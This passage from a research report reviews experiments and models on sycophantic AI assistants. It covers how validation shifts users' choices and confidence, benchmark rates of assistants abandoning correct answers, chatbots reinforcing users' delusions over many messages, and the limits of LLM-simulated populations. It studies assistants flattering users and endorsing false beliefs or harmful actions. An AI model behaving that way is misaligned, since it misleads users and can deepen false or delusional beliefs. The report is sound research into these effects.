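The task probably matters too. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral decisions, or between those with and without a right answer. But none of their tasks involved the participant's own quarrels or a partisan cause, where they say validation may have more effect. Their chatbot could also teach participants something, such as how to calculate a tax bill, while the chatbot in the number game could contribute only its choice of examples.

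The measures differ as well. Batista and Griffiths report confidence, and Cheng and colleagues report how strongly people felt they were in the right. Neither result directly conflicts with Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where choices moved closer together even as confidence rose. A simulation of the same conversations would therefore predict growing extremity if fitted to confidence, but convergence if fitted to choices.

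The studies agree more on what makes validation effective. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on choices better than agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment separated facts from validation, and found that one-sided facts drove the change in attitudes while validation drove enjoyment. In the number game, people whose chatbot was told to flatter them, but not which numbers to show, did no worse than people using the ordinary chatbot, and 11.8% of them found the rule. So a response rule should mainly describe which arguments the assistant selects, since the assistant's tone matters more for how often people come back.

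### How much validation do people want?

The preferences users report also depend on the alternatives they are offered. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were about 13% more willing to return to an endorsing chatbot than to a disapproving one. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled validating, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% chose the validating one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

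Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary validation with heavier validation. On five-point scales, participants rated the heavier version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, but they give developers no reason to add more validation. Together, the studies suggest that most people like some validation and that current assistants already provide about as much as they want.

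Developers do not seem to be making their models much more validating. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the 60 standard opening messages from their experiment to 54 other language models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This imbalance has grown slightly since 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant, and at that rate it would take about ten years to reach the level of the more validating chatbot in the experiment. The comparison covers only first replies, and it leaves out the newest models because it dates from the first half of 2026.

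In this experiment, the choices of people who use AI at least weekly moved closer together than those of less frequent users. So frequent users, who might have been the most susceptible, were not a vulnerable minority whose effect the average hid.

### Does the effect build up?

Experiments with a single conversation cannot show whether effects accumulate. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, users' certainty stayed flat. The validating assistant also did not lead them to rate themselves more favourably than the average person, although Rathje and colleagues found this effect after brief conversations. The assistant in the three-week experiment kept no memory between conversations, so the results may understate the effect of one that does.

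Persuasion studies give some idea of how quickly effects fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. The earlier illustration assumed a loss of only 17% a month, so the effects of monthly conversations added up to 5.7 times the effect of one. If only 40% remains each month, they add up to about 1.7 times. But the part that remains after the first month may fade more slowly. If 40% remains after one month and 15% after ten, roughly as in the longer follow-up described earlier, and the effect keeps fading at the same rate as between those two points, the total is about 4.9 times.

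The eight-week field experiment by Kalla is the best guide to everyday use, although its chatbot argued against users' views instead of validating them. Views shifted by 0.034 standard deviations in total, or about 0.004 a week. For someone one standard deviation from neutral, a push of the same size away from neutral would strengthen their leaning by 0.4% a week, whereas the illustrations in this report used 2% a round. Even if friends and old habits had undone 5% of the accumulated shift every week, the push would have been only about 0.5% a week. Whether validation moves views as much as counter-argument does is unknown, but the study of strengthening and weakening suggests that it may move them less.

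People who develop delusions may follow a different course. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Ashish Mehta and colleagues analysed 390,447 messages exchanged between 19 such people and their chatbots. In their statistical model, every message that endorses a delusion makes later endorsements more likely, and this influence fades exponentially. The table shows the four kinds of influence, with strength in log-odds and half-life in messages written by the party being influenced. The last column, calculated from the half-lives, illustrates how large the accumulated influence would become, relative to that of a single message, if every message endorsed a delusion.

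| Influence | Strength | Half-life in messages | Limit of accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.7 times |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 4.2 times |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 4.0 times |

Users had a strong but brief influence on chatbots. The largest accumulated influence was that of chatbots on their own later messages. It roughly tripled the odds of another endorsement, on average, while the chatbots' influence on users multiplied the odds by about 1.5. In most of the models in this report, the assistant's reply depends on the user's views, not on its own earlier messages. If the chat logs are typical, these models miss the main way a delusion survives within a conversation, and an assistant might continue a delusion for several messages after the user has begun to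 doubt it.

Most of the participants behind these figures came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the data contain no ordinary users for comparison. A language model labelled the messages, and when it classed a user's message as delusional, human raters agreed about two thirds of the time. The labels describe what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. A conversation that stays on one subject will also contain runs of similar messages, which the statistical model could count as influence. An experiment could distinguish the two, but deliberately inducing delusions would be unethical. The half-lives count messages, not days, so they don't measure how a belief changes between conversations.

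### Benchmark rates are not validation rates

A simulation also needs a rate at which the assistant validates users' beliefs. The 50–70% range that Chandra and colleagues treat as typical comes from SycEval, a benchmark by Fanous and colleagues in which users dispute an AI model's answers to mathematical and medical questions. According to Batista and Griffiths, 58.2% of cases in SycEval were classed as sycophantic, but the AI model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7%. The rest appear to be changes towards the correct answer, which would help the user.

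The choice between these figures changes the prediction. For a naive user and an assistant that can invent facts, a false belief can last if the validation rate is above 1/6 (16.7%). The total of 58.2% is far above this threshold, while 14.7% is just below it.

Strictly speaking, neither figure is a validation rate. In the model, even an impartial assistant agrees with a falsely certain user in 40% of rounds, because the evidence is mixed. If A is the share of replies that agree with her, the validation rate is

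(A − 0.4) / 0.6

Another study that Batista and Griffiths cite found that seven families of language models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. By this formula, the average corresponds to a validation rate of about 40%, and the range to rates from 11% to 92%. But the formula is only right for questions where the evidence is as mixed as in the model. An impartial assistant should almost never agree that 7 × 8 is 54, so nearly all agreement with a mistake like that would be validation.

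Rates can also leave out many replies. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 language models 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal actions, and report that the models endorsed 47% on average. This figure counts only replies that explicitly took a side. The median model gave 1,432 such replies, so explicit endorsements made up only about 10% of all its replies. A modeller should choose between these figures based on how people respond to the remaining replies, which some users would also take as approval.

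The 62% share of supporting arguments in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is a more suitable starting point for estimating the validation rate, because it comes from conversations in which the assistant could answer for or against. If an impartial assistant would have given equally many arguments on each side, a 62% share corresponds to a validation rate of 24%, and a 77.3% share to about 55%. Both rates are above the 1/6 threshold, so the model would predict lasting false beliefs even with the ordinary chatbot, whereas real participants became more accurate. A better estimate of the validation rate would not resolve this discrepancy, which more likely comes from how the simulated user responds to arguments.

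### What the results imply for the models

The next table translates the experiments into the quantities that models use. The conversions are illustrative.

| Study | Quantity | Implied sign and size |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ordinary chatbot | Validation minus information, per conversation | −0.21 |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, more validating chatbot | The same | −0.03, possibly zero |
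| *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* | Factor by which one example from an ordinary chatbot multiplies the user's odds | About 1.1 for a user who starts 60% confident; Chandra and colleagues assume 1.5 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Validation minus disapproval, per conversation | Positive, about 1 point out of 7; validation's share unknown |
| *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* | Validation of political views | Positive on instruction, otherwise near zero |
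| *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* | The same | Near zero even on instruction |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Growth of certainty over three weeks | Zero or slightly negative |
| Kalla | Weekly push from everyday use | About 0.4–0.5% of a standard deviation, for argument against the user |
| *The Dynamics of Delusion* | Dependence of replies on the assistant's earlier replies | Positive and longer-lasting than its influence on the user |

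The first two rows come from the three-force model. Without any social pull, a conversation multiplies the difference between two people by 1 + c(g − k), where c is the weight of consulting, g is validation and k is the pull of information. The ordinary chatbot reduced the difference to 0.79 times its original size, so c(g − k) is −0.21.

To separate validation from information, we must also assume that an assistant giving equally many arguments for each side doesn't validate at all, and that the effect on the gap changes linearly with the share of supporting arguments. Under these assumptions, the pull of information (ck) is about 0.35 per conversation, while validation (cg) is about 0.14 for the ordinary chatbot and 0.32 for the more validating one. The two would balance if about 80% of the arguments supported the user's leaning.

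At that point, one opposing argument has as much effect as four supporting ones, whereas the naive user in the model by Chandra and colleagues weighs them equally. If she used the four-to-one ratio instead, a false belief could last only if more than 80% of replies supported it. An assistant that invents facts would need a validation rate above two thirds to sustain the belief, and a factual assistant choosing between two facts could never sustain it.

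But the ratio cannot stay that high. If it did, a user who is right and consults an impartial assistant would also keep drifting back towards even odds and never become sure of the truth, because only 60% of the replies she hears support her. Opposing arguments probably count for so much because they are new to the user, so they should count for less as she hears them again. In the three-force model, if the pull of information fell by about 60% while validation stayed the same, the ordinary chatbot would stop narrowing differences, and any further fall would make it widen them. Conlon and Schwardmann found no such decline over ten decisions, but each decision was about a new subject.

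## Why are the models hard to test against real populations?

The experiments described so far measured individuals, whereas the models make predictions about populations. Comparing opinion surveys from before and after assistants became common could show that opinions have spread apart, but several different causes would produce the same pattern.

### One trend with three explanations

In the three-force model, for example, small differences between people settle at 0.83 times their initial size when the anchor strength is 0.05, the social pull is 0.03, the weight of consulting is 0.1, validation is 0.2 and there is no pull of information. The table shows the effect of changing one quantity. The last column gives the corresponding figure for a slight leaning that everyone shares.

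| Change | Settled differences, relative to initial | Settled common leaning, relative to initial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| Validation rises from 0.2 to 0.3 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Weight of consulting rises from 0.1 to 0.15 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Social pull falls from 0.03 to 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.67 |

More validation, more use and less social contact each widen the differences in opinion by a fifth. They also produce the same differences in every round, so researchers could not tell them apart even with a perfect weekly survey of those differences. Measuring the average opinion helps a little, because less social contact leaves it unchanged. But more validation and more use still have identical effects, because only their product enters the equation. To separate them, researchers have to measure how much people use the assistant.

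This is a problem of identifiability, or whether data could distinguish one set of parameter values from another. Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds in *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*. A parameter is structurally identifiable if ideal data would reveal its value, and practically identifiable if the limited, noisy data available to researchers would reveal it. In the example, validation and use are not structurally identifiable, so a larger survey would not help.

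One remedy is pattern-oriented modelling, which requires a model to match several patterns at once, such as the spread, the average and the behaviour of individuals. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes it as a way to filter out models that produce the right result through the wrong mechanism.

Even simple models can be hard to fit to excellent data. Borile and colleagues simulated the bounded-confidence model of Deffuant and colleagues, then tried to recover its two parameters, the confidence bound and the step size, from the simulated records. They knew everyone's starting opinion, who met whom and which meetings changed opinions. Their estimate of the confidence bound became accurate as the number of meetings grew, but their estimate of the step size remained too high. When they estimated the two together, several pairs of values sometimes fitted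 better than any similar pair, so a search could stop at the wrong one.

No survey of a real population contains records as complete as a simulation's. *Randomized opinion dynamics over networks* (2018) notes that one method of working out who influences whom needs people's first and final opinions on several topics, which are hard to collect. In simulations for *Learning Opinion Dynamics From Social Traces* (2020), individual opinions were harder to recover when the population reached consensus. If assistants make people's opinions more alike, their effect may therefore be harder to reconstruct afterwards.

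### What real data leave out

Companies hold most records of conversations with assistants, so outsiders rarely know how often an assistant agreed with a particular user. The collections researchers have studied cover unusual groups, such as the visitors to one website in WildChat or the 19 people with delusions in *The Dynamics of Delusion*. Starnini and colleagues suggest data donation, in which members of the public give researchers records of their opinions and interactions. An experiment can require participants to share their chats, but people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

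Users also choose how much to consult an assistant. If lonely people use assistants more and also hold more extreme views, heavy users will look more extreme even if the assistant has no effect on their views. Random assignment removes this problem and creates a control group, which is otherwise hard to find because assistants spread through many countries at about the same time. Comparing opinions before and after assistants arrived would not separate their effects from those of elections, wars and economic changes in the same years.

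Assistants change while researchers study them. An experimenter can keep one version running throughout, but the results then apply to a version that most people may no longer use. Social media research has met a similar difficulty. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, changing people's feeds did not reduce polarized attitudes. Starnini and colleagues point out that Meta was using special measures against misinformation at the time, so the results may not apply to the platforms' usual operation.

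Survey answers are hard to convert to a model's opinion scale. On a survey scale from 0 to 10, one point corresponds to 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a respondent may give the same answer for months while the opinion in the model drifts. Scales without a midpoint cause another error, because many people treat 5 as the middle of a scale from 1 to 10, when the true middle is 5.5. A direct conversion places these neutral people at −0.11, and a model with validation would then push them towards the negative end. Random assignment doesn't solve this. Researchers need to use finer scales, ask several questions on each topic and state how they convert the answers.

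Users influence people who do not use an assistant, so comparing users with non-users in the same community underestimates the total effect. An experiment can avoid most of this bias by assigning whole groups of connected people to the same kind of assistant.

### The record of older models

Opinion-dynamics researchers distinguish calibration, which sets a model's parameters from measurements, from validation in the statistical sense, which checks its predictions against other data. Starnini and colleagues describe many attempts at both, but note that reviewers have complained for more than a decade that there are far more models than data.

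Laboratory tests support some of the basic rules. People usually move towards an opinion they hear, if they move at all. Experimenters have not reliably found distancing, where people move away from the opinion. A follow-up study found weak evidence for it only when strong disagreement coincided with ideological difference.

The evidence for bounded confidence is mixed. In one experiment, people mostly kept their opinions, and whether they did depended on how confident they and the other person were, not on how far apart their opinions were. In another, on wealth redistribution, people who felt closer to a peer moved closer to that peer's opinion. So even a basic rule may hold for some topics or settings but not others.

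Many models predict that a population will end in consensus or in two opposed camps, but European surveys rarely show either. The distributions of answers often have five peaks, at the centre, at both ends and partway towards each end. They are also stable, differing less from year to year than between countries or topics. Yet surveys that follow the same people show that individuals often change their answers. A successful model has to reproduce both the stable distribution and the individual changes. The surveys that follow individuals usually don't record whom those people talk to, so it is hard to learn from them why people change.

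A good fit to past data is weaker evidence than it seems. The voter model, in which people copy the opinion of a randomly chosen contact, reproduces how vote shares varied between US counties in presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. Other researchers explained similar data using both influence between people and influence from outside. Since both explanations fit, we cannot tell from the vote shares alone how much voters influenced one another. Modellers have also published predictions for the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, but two results are a weak test because someone tossing a coin for each would have a one-in-four chance of getting both right.

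Models that fit the same past data can also give very different forecasts. Suppose that validation increases differences between people by 2% a round and social pull reduces them by 1%. After five rounds, differences have grown by 5.1% without an anchor and by 4.6% with an anchor of 0.05, which pulls people 5% of the way back to their starting views each round. A survey of 1,000 people typically measures the spread with an error of about 2%, which is too large to distinguish the two models. After 100 rounds, differences have grown by 170% without the anchor but by only 25% with it. A researcher who chose a model by its fit to the first five rounds would therefore have almost no basis for the 100-round forecast.

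### Language models in place of people

Some researchers work around the shortage of human data by having language models play the people, as Qiu and colleagues did in their lock-in simulations. These simulations cost little to run and produce realistic conversations, but they can stand in for human data only if the simulated people change their minds as real people do.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this for individual people in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants rated their view on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments and rated it again. Six language models then simulated each participant, given that person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and starting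 view, along with the same comments.

With the real starting views, five of the six models showed no systematic error towards either side, but their answers for individuals were off by 0.64 to 0.82 points on average. The sixth model's were off by 0.90. In all six, the simulated views changed more often than people's did, but by smaller steps, and the models mostly gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. Their rankings of how convincing the comments were had almost no relation to the participants' rankings.

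The results were much worse when the models had to infer the starting views from the personal details. All six got the distribution of starting views wrong, and the final views they produced then differed systematically from those of the participants. Removing the demographic and personality details did not consistently change the models' accuracy.

Small errors are a serious problem for simulations with many rounds. Even if the first round starts from real opinions, the second starts from simulated ones that are already slightly wrong. Pohl and colleagues call the possible accumulation of such errors "simulation drift". They tested only one round, so they did not measure how fast it happens.

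Studies of longer simulations suggest that starting views can soon stop mattering. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed topics such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The classical averaging rule predicts the final consensus from the starting opinions and each member's position in the network. It correctly predicted whether a group would end up in favour, neutral or against in 32% of cases, about as often as random guessing. Groups that started mostly in favour of bitcoin could end up against it, and groups discussing veganism tended to end up in favour of it.

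The network affected how quickly the simulated people agreed, much as classical theory predicts. When the prompts gave them a numerical weight for their own previous opinion, the final spread of opinions was about half as large as without one. A researcher who added these numbers only to make the simulation more precise would also have made consensus more likely.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small language models responded to another opinion. Each model received a claim, its earlier confidence in it and a peer's confidence, and then stated its new confidence. Across 73,080 measurements, between 22% and 68% of a model's new confidence levels fell outside the range between its earlier confidence and the peer's, which could not happen if the model were averaging the two. Dhayalkar then used the measured responses to simulate populations of 10,000.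 The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average confidence, and populations based on four of the eight models came to believe false claims.

Groups of 12 real language-model agents gave a similar result. Changing the shape of the network moved their final confidence in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the language model moved it by up to 82 points. The largest model tested had nine billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently.

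In some simulations, however, the shape of the network matters. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had 100 agents debate whether a ship remains the same after all its parts have been replaced. Half began strongly in favour and half strongly against. With a small Llama model, the agents moved towards agreeing that the ship remains the same, and they moved faster when the two sides were in frequent contact. With a small Gemma model, the two camps stayed almost unchanged in every network. When the prompt also included their contacts' opinions, many Gemma agents changed their own, and the shape of the network began to affect the results. Lasting polarization in the simulation therefore depended on the language model and on whether the prompt included contacts' opinions.

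### How a built-in tendency can decide the result

A language model has its own default view on many topics, which can override the opinion that a researcher assigns to it. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separate this pull from the influence of the other speaker. Leaving out how the effects fade over a discussion, and some smaller biases, their rule for each speaker's change of opinion is

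α(other's opinion − own opinion) + β(b − own opinion)

Here α is the strength of the other speaker's influence, and β is the strength of the model's built-in pull toward its default view, b. When two speakers influence each other equally, the first term cancels out of their average. The average then moves a fraction β of the way to b in every round, however persuasive the speakers are.

Suppose the scale runs from −2 to 2, the default view is 1 and the built-in pull is 0.3. A pair that starts with an average of −1 reaches 0.66 after five rounds, while a pair that starts at 1 stays there. Most of the initial difference between the pairs has disappeared, but neither conversation caused the change. Brockers and colleagues tested six language models on 12 topics and found that the default view was the strongest influence in most of them. Retraining one model on messages that expressed a particular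 opinion about climate change moved its default view toward that opinion.

The problem is worse because agents' first opinions have little influence on their later ones. Probine and colleagues found that the weight of an agent's first opinion never exceeded 0.04 per step in their full model, while the weight of the built-in view was between 0.17 and 0.37. In an illustrative calculation from these weights, first opinions contribute at most 12% to where an agent's opinion settles, and the built-in view contributes the rest. People often keep their opinion after hearing another one, so influences that would barely change people's opinions could greatly change those of a population of language models.

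Simulated users may themselves be sycophantic, which is especially troublesome in a study of validating assistants. A sycophantic user becomes more extreme by accepting an assistant's stronger version of their view in private, but accepts friends' views when talking with them, so the group converges. Both results would come from the simulated user's tendency to agree, so neither would be evidence about people.

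The prompt can add to this tendency. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), each agent sees a list of everyone else's current opinions but not its own, and has no memory of earlier rounds. This can be a sensible way to study AI agents. But if researchers used such an agent to represent a person, the design itself would make conformity likely, because the agent has no record of its own opinion to maintain.

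Even the layout of a prompt can change the results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues had language models play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. When they presented the same description of a player in a different format, GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation changed by 76 percentage points. Another model's rate changed by only one point, so one model's sensitivity to format is a poor guide to another's.

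### The case for cheap, controlled tests

Defenders of these simulations can justify them without claiming that language models accurately copy people. Experiments on whole social networks are slow and expensive, whereas a simulation can run the same society hundreds of times and change one feature at a time. It can also test conditions that would be unethical to impose on people, such as months of encouragement for a delusion.

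In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of 100-member societies, covering six political topics and six language models, and varied the members' personalities. Societies with more varied personalities had a wider spread of opinions but were less divided into separate camps. Two researchers who each used only one of these measures could have drawn opposite conclusions, which is useful to know before designing a study of people.

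His checks also found that one measure gave different results in different language models. Because every society had also discussed a neutral topic, Bin Tareaf could trace the discrepancy to the models' styles of answering rather than to a real difference between the societies. He reports the measures that failed his checks alongside those that passed.

Critics and defenders may agree more than they seem to. Ye and colleagues accept simulations with modest checks as a source of hypotheses, but ask for stronger checks before researchers use them to explain a social process, and the strongest before anyone bases policy on them. By that standard, few simulations are fit for more than suggesting hypotheses. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed the field in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* and found that most of it had not dealt adequately with validation.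 They argue that language models may make this long-standing problem worse, because nobody can inspect the rules by which the simulated people decide.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a two-stage check in which a simulation first reproduces known experiments and then predicts the results of new ones. A simulation of people who use a validating assistant could start by reproducing the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, whose main result most experts failed to predict. But a language model may have been trained on descriptions of a published experiment, so predicting new results is the more important stage.

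### A test that could separate the models

Researchers could test the models by recruiting groups of people who already talk to one another, such as clubs, student residences or small workplaces. They would randomly assign each group either an ordinary assistant or a less validating version of it, so nobody would get more validation than existing products provide. All the assistant users in a group would get the same version. Both versions would stay unchanged for six months, and participants would share with the researchers their conversations with these and any other assistants. Every month, all group members, including those who use no assistant, would report their opinions, their confidence in them and whom they had talked to.

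Assigning whole groups matters because users influence non-users. Suppose validation adds 2% a round to a user's leaning, the anchor is 0.05, the social pull is 0.03 and the comparison assistant has no effect. If everyone in a population uses the validating assistant, a slight common leaning eventually becomes 67% stronger. If a trial randomly assigns individuals within one mixed population, the leaning becomes 48% stronger in the half using the validating assistant and 11% stronger in the other half. The measured difference is 37 percentage points, little more than half the true effect. If the trial randomly assigns groups instead, and a fifth of each person's contacts are outside their own group, the difference is 57 points.

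The likely effect is much smaller. Suppose the ordinary assistant strengthens leanings by 0.5% a week more than the less validating one, roughly the size of the weekly effect implied by Kalla's eight-week experiment with a chatbot that argued against users. With an anchor of 0.05, the average difference after six months would be about 0.06 standard deviations. The study would need roughly 3,000 people for each version, or 150 groups of 20, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. This estimate assumes that people's first answers strongly predict their later ones and that members of a group are only slightly more alike than strangers. If the effect were half as large, the study would need four times as many people.

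After six months, everyone would switch to the same neutral assistant for another three or four months. This would test for anchors, which the first part of the study could easily miss. The table lists four questions on which the models differ. Its figures are illustrative and use the same anchor and social pull as above.

| Question | One prediction | Rival prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Does validation outweigh shared information? | Opinions spread apart with the ordinary assistant | Opinions move closer together with both assistants, but less with the ordinary one |
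| Do first opinions anchor people? | After the switch, half of the shift in the average disappears in about 14 weeks | The average stays where it is |
| Do users influence non-users? | Where half the group uses the assistant, non-users shift about a quarter as much as users | Only users shift |
| Does validation weaken social pull? | Users of the ordinary assistant respond less to their friends' opinions | Both groups respond equally |

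Each team of modellers would register numerical predictions before the study began, with margins of error and a scoring method. Otherwise, a team could adjust its parameters afterwards until its model fitted the results. The comparison should also include a prediction that the distribution of opinions will not change. Such distributions are so stable that this prediction would be hard to beat, and a model that failed to beat it would have added nothing to the forecast.

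The study would assign the level of validation at random, measure the amount of use from the conversations, and estimate social pull from the monthly reports. It could therefore separate the three explanations, which a survey trend cannot do. It could not test the feedback loop in which developers train new assistants on what users write, because that loop takes longer than a few months and affects all groups at once.
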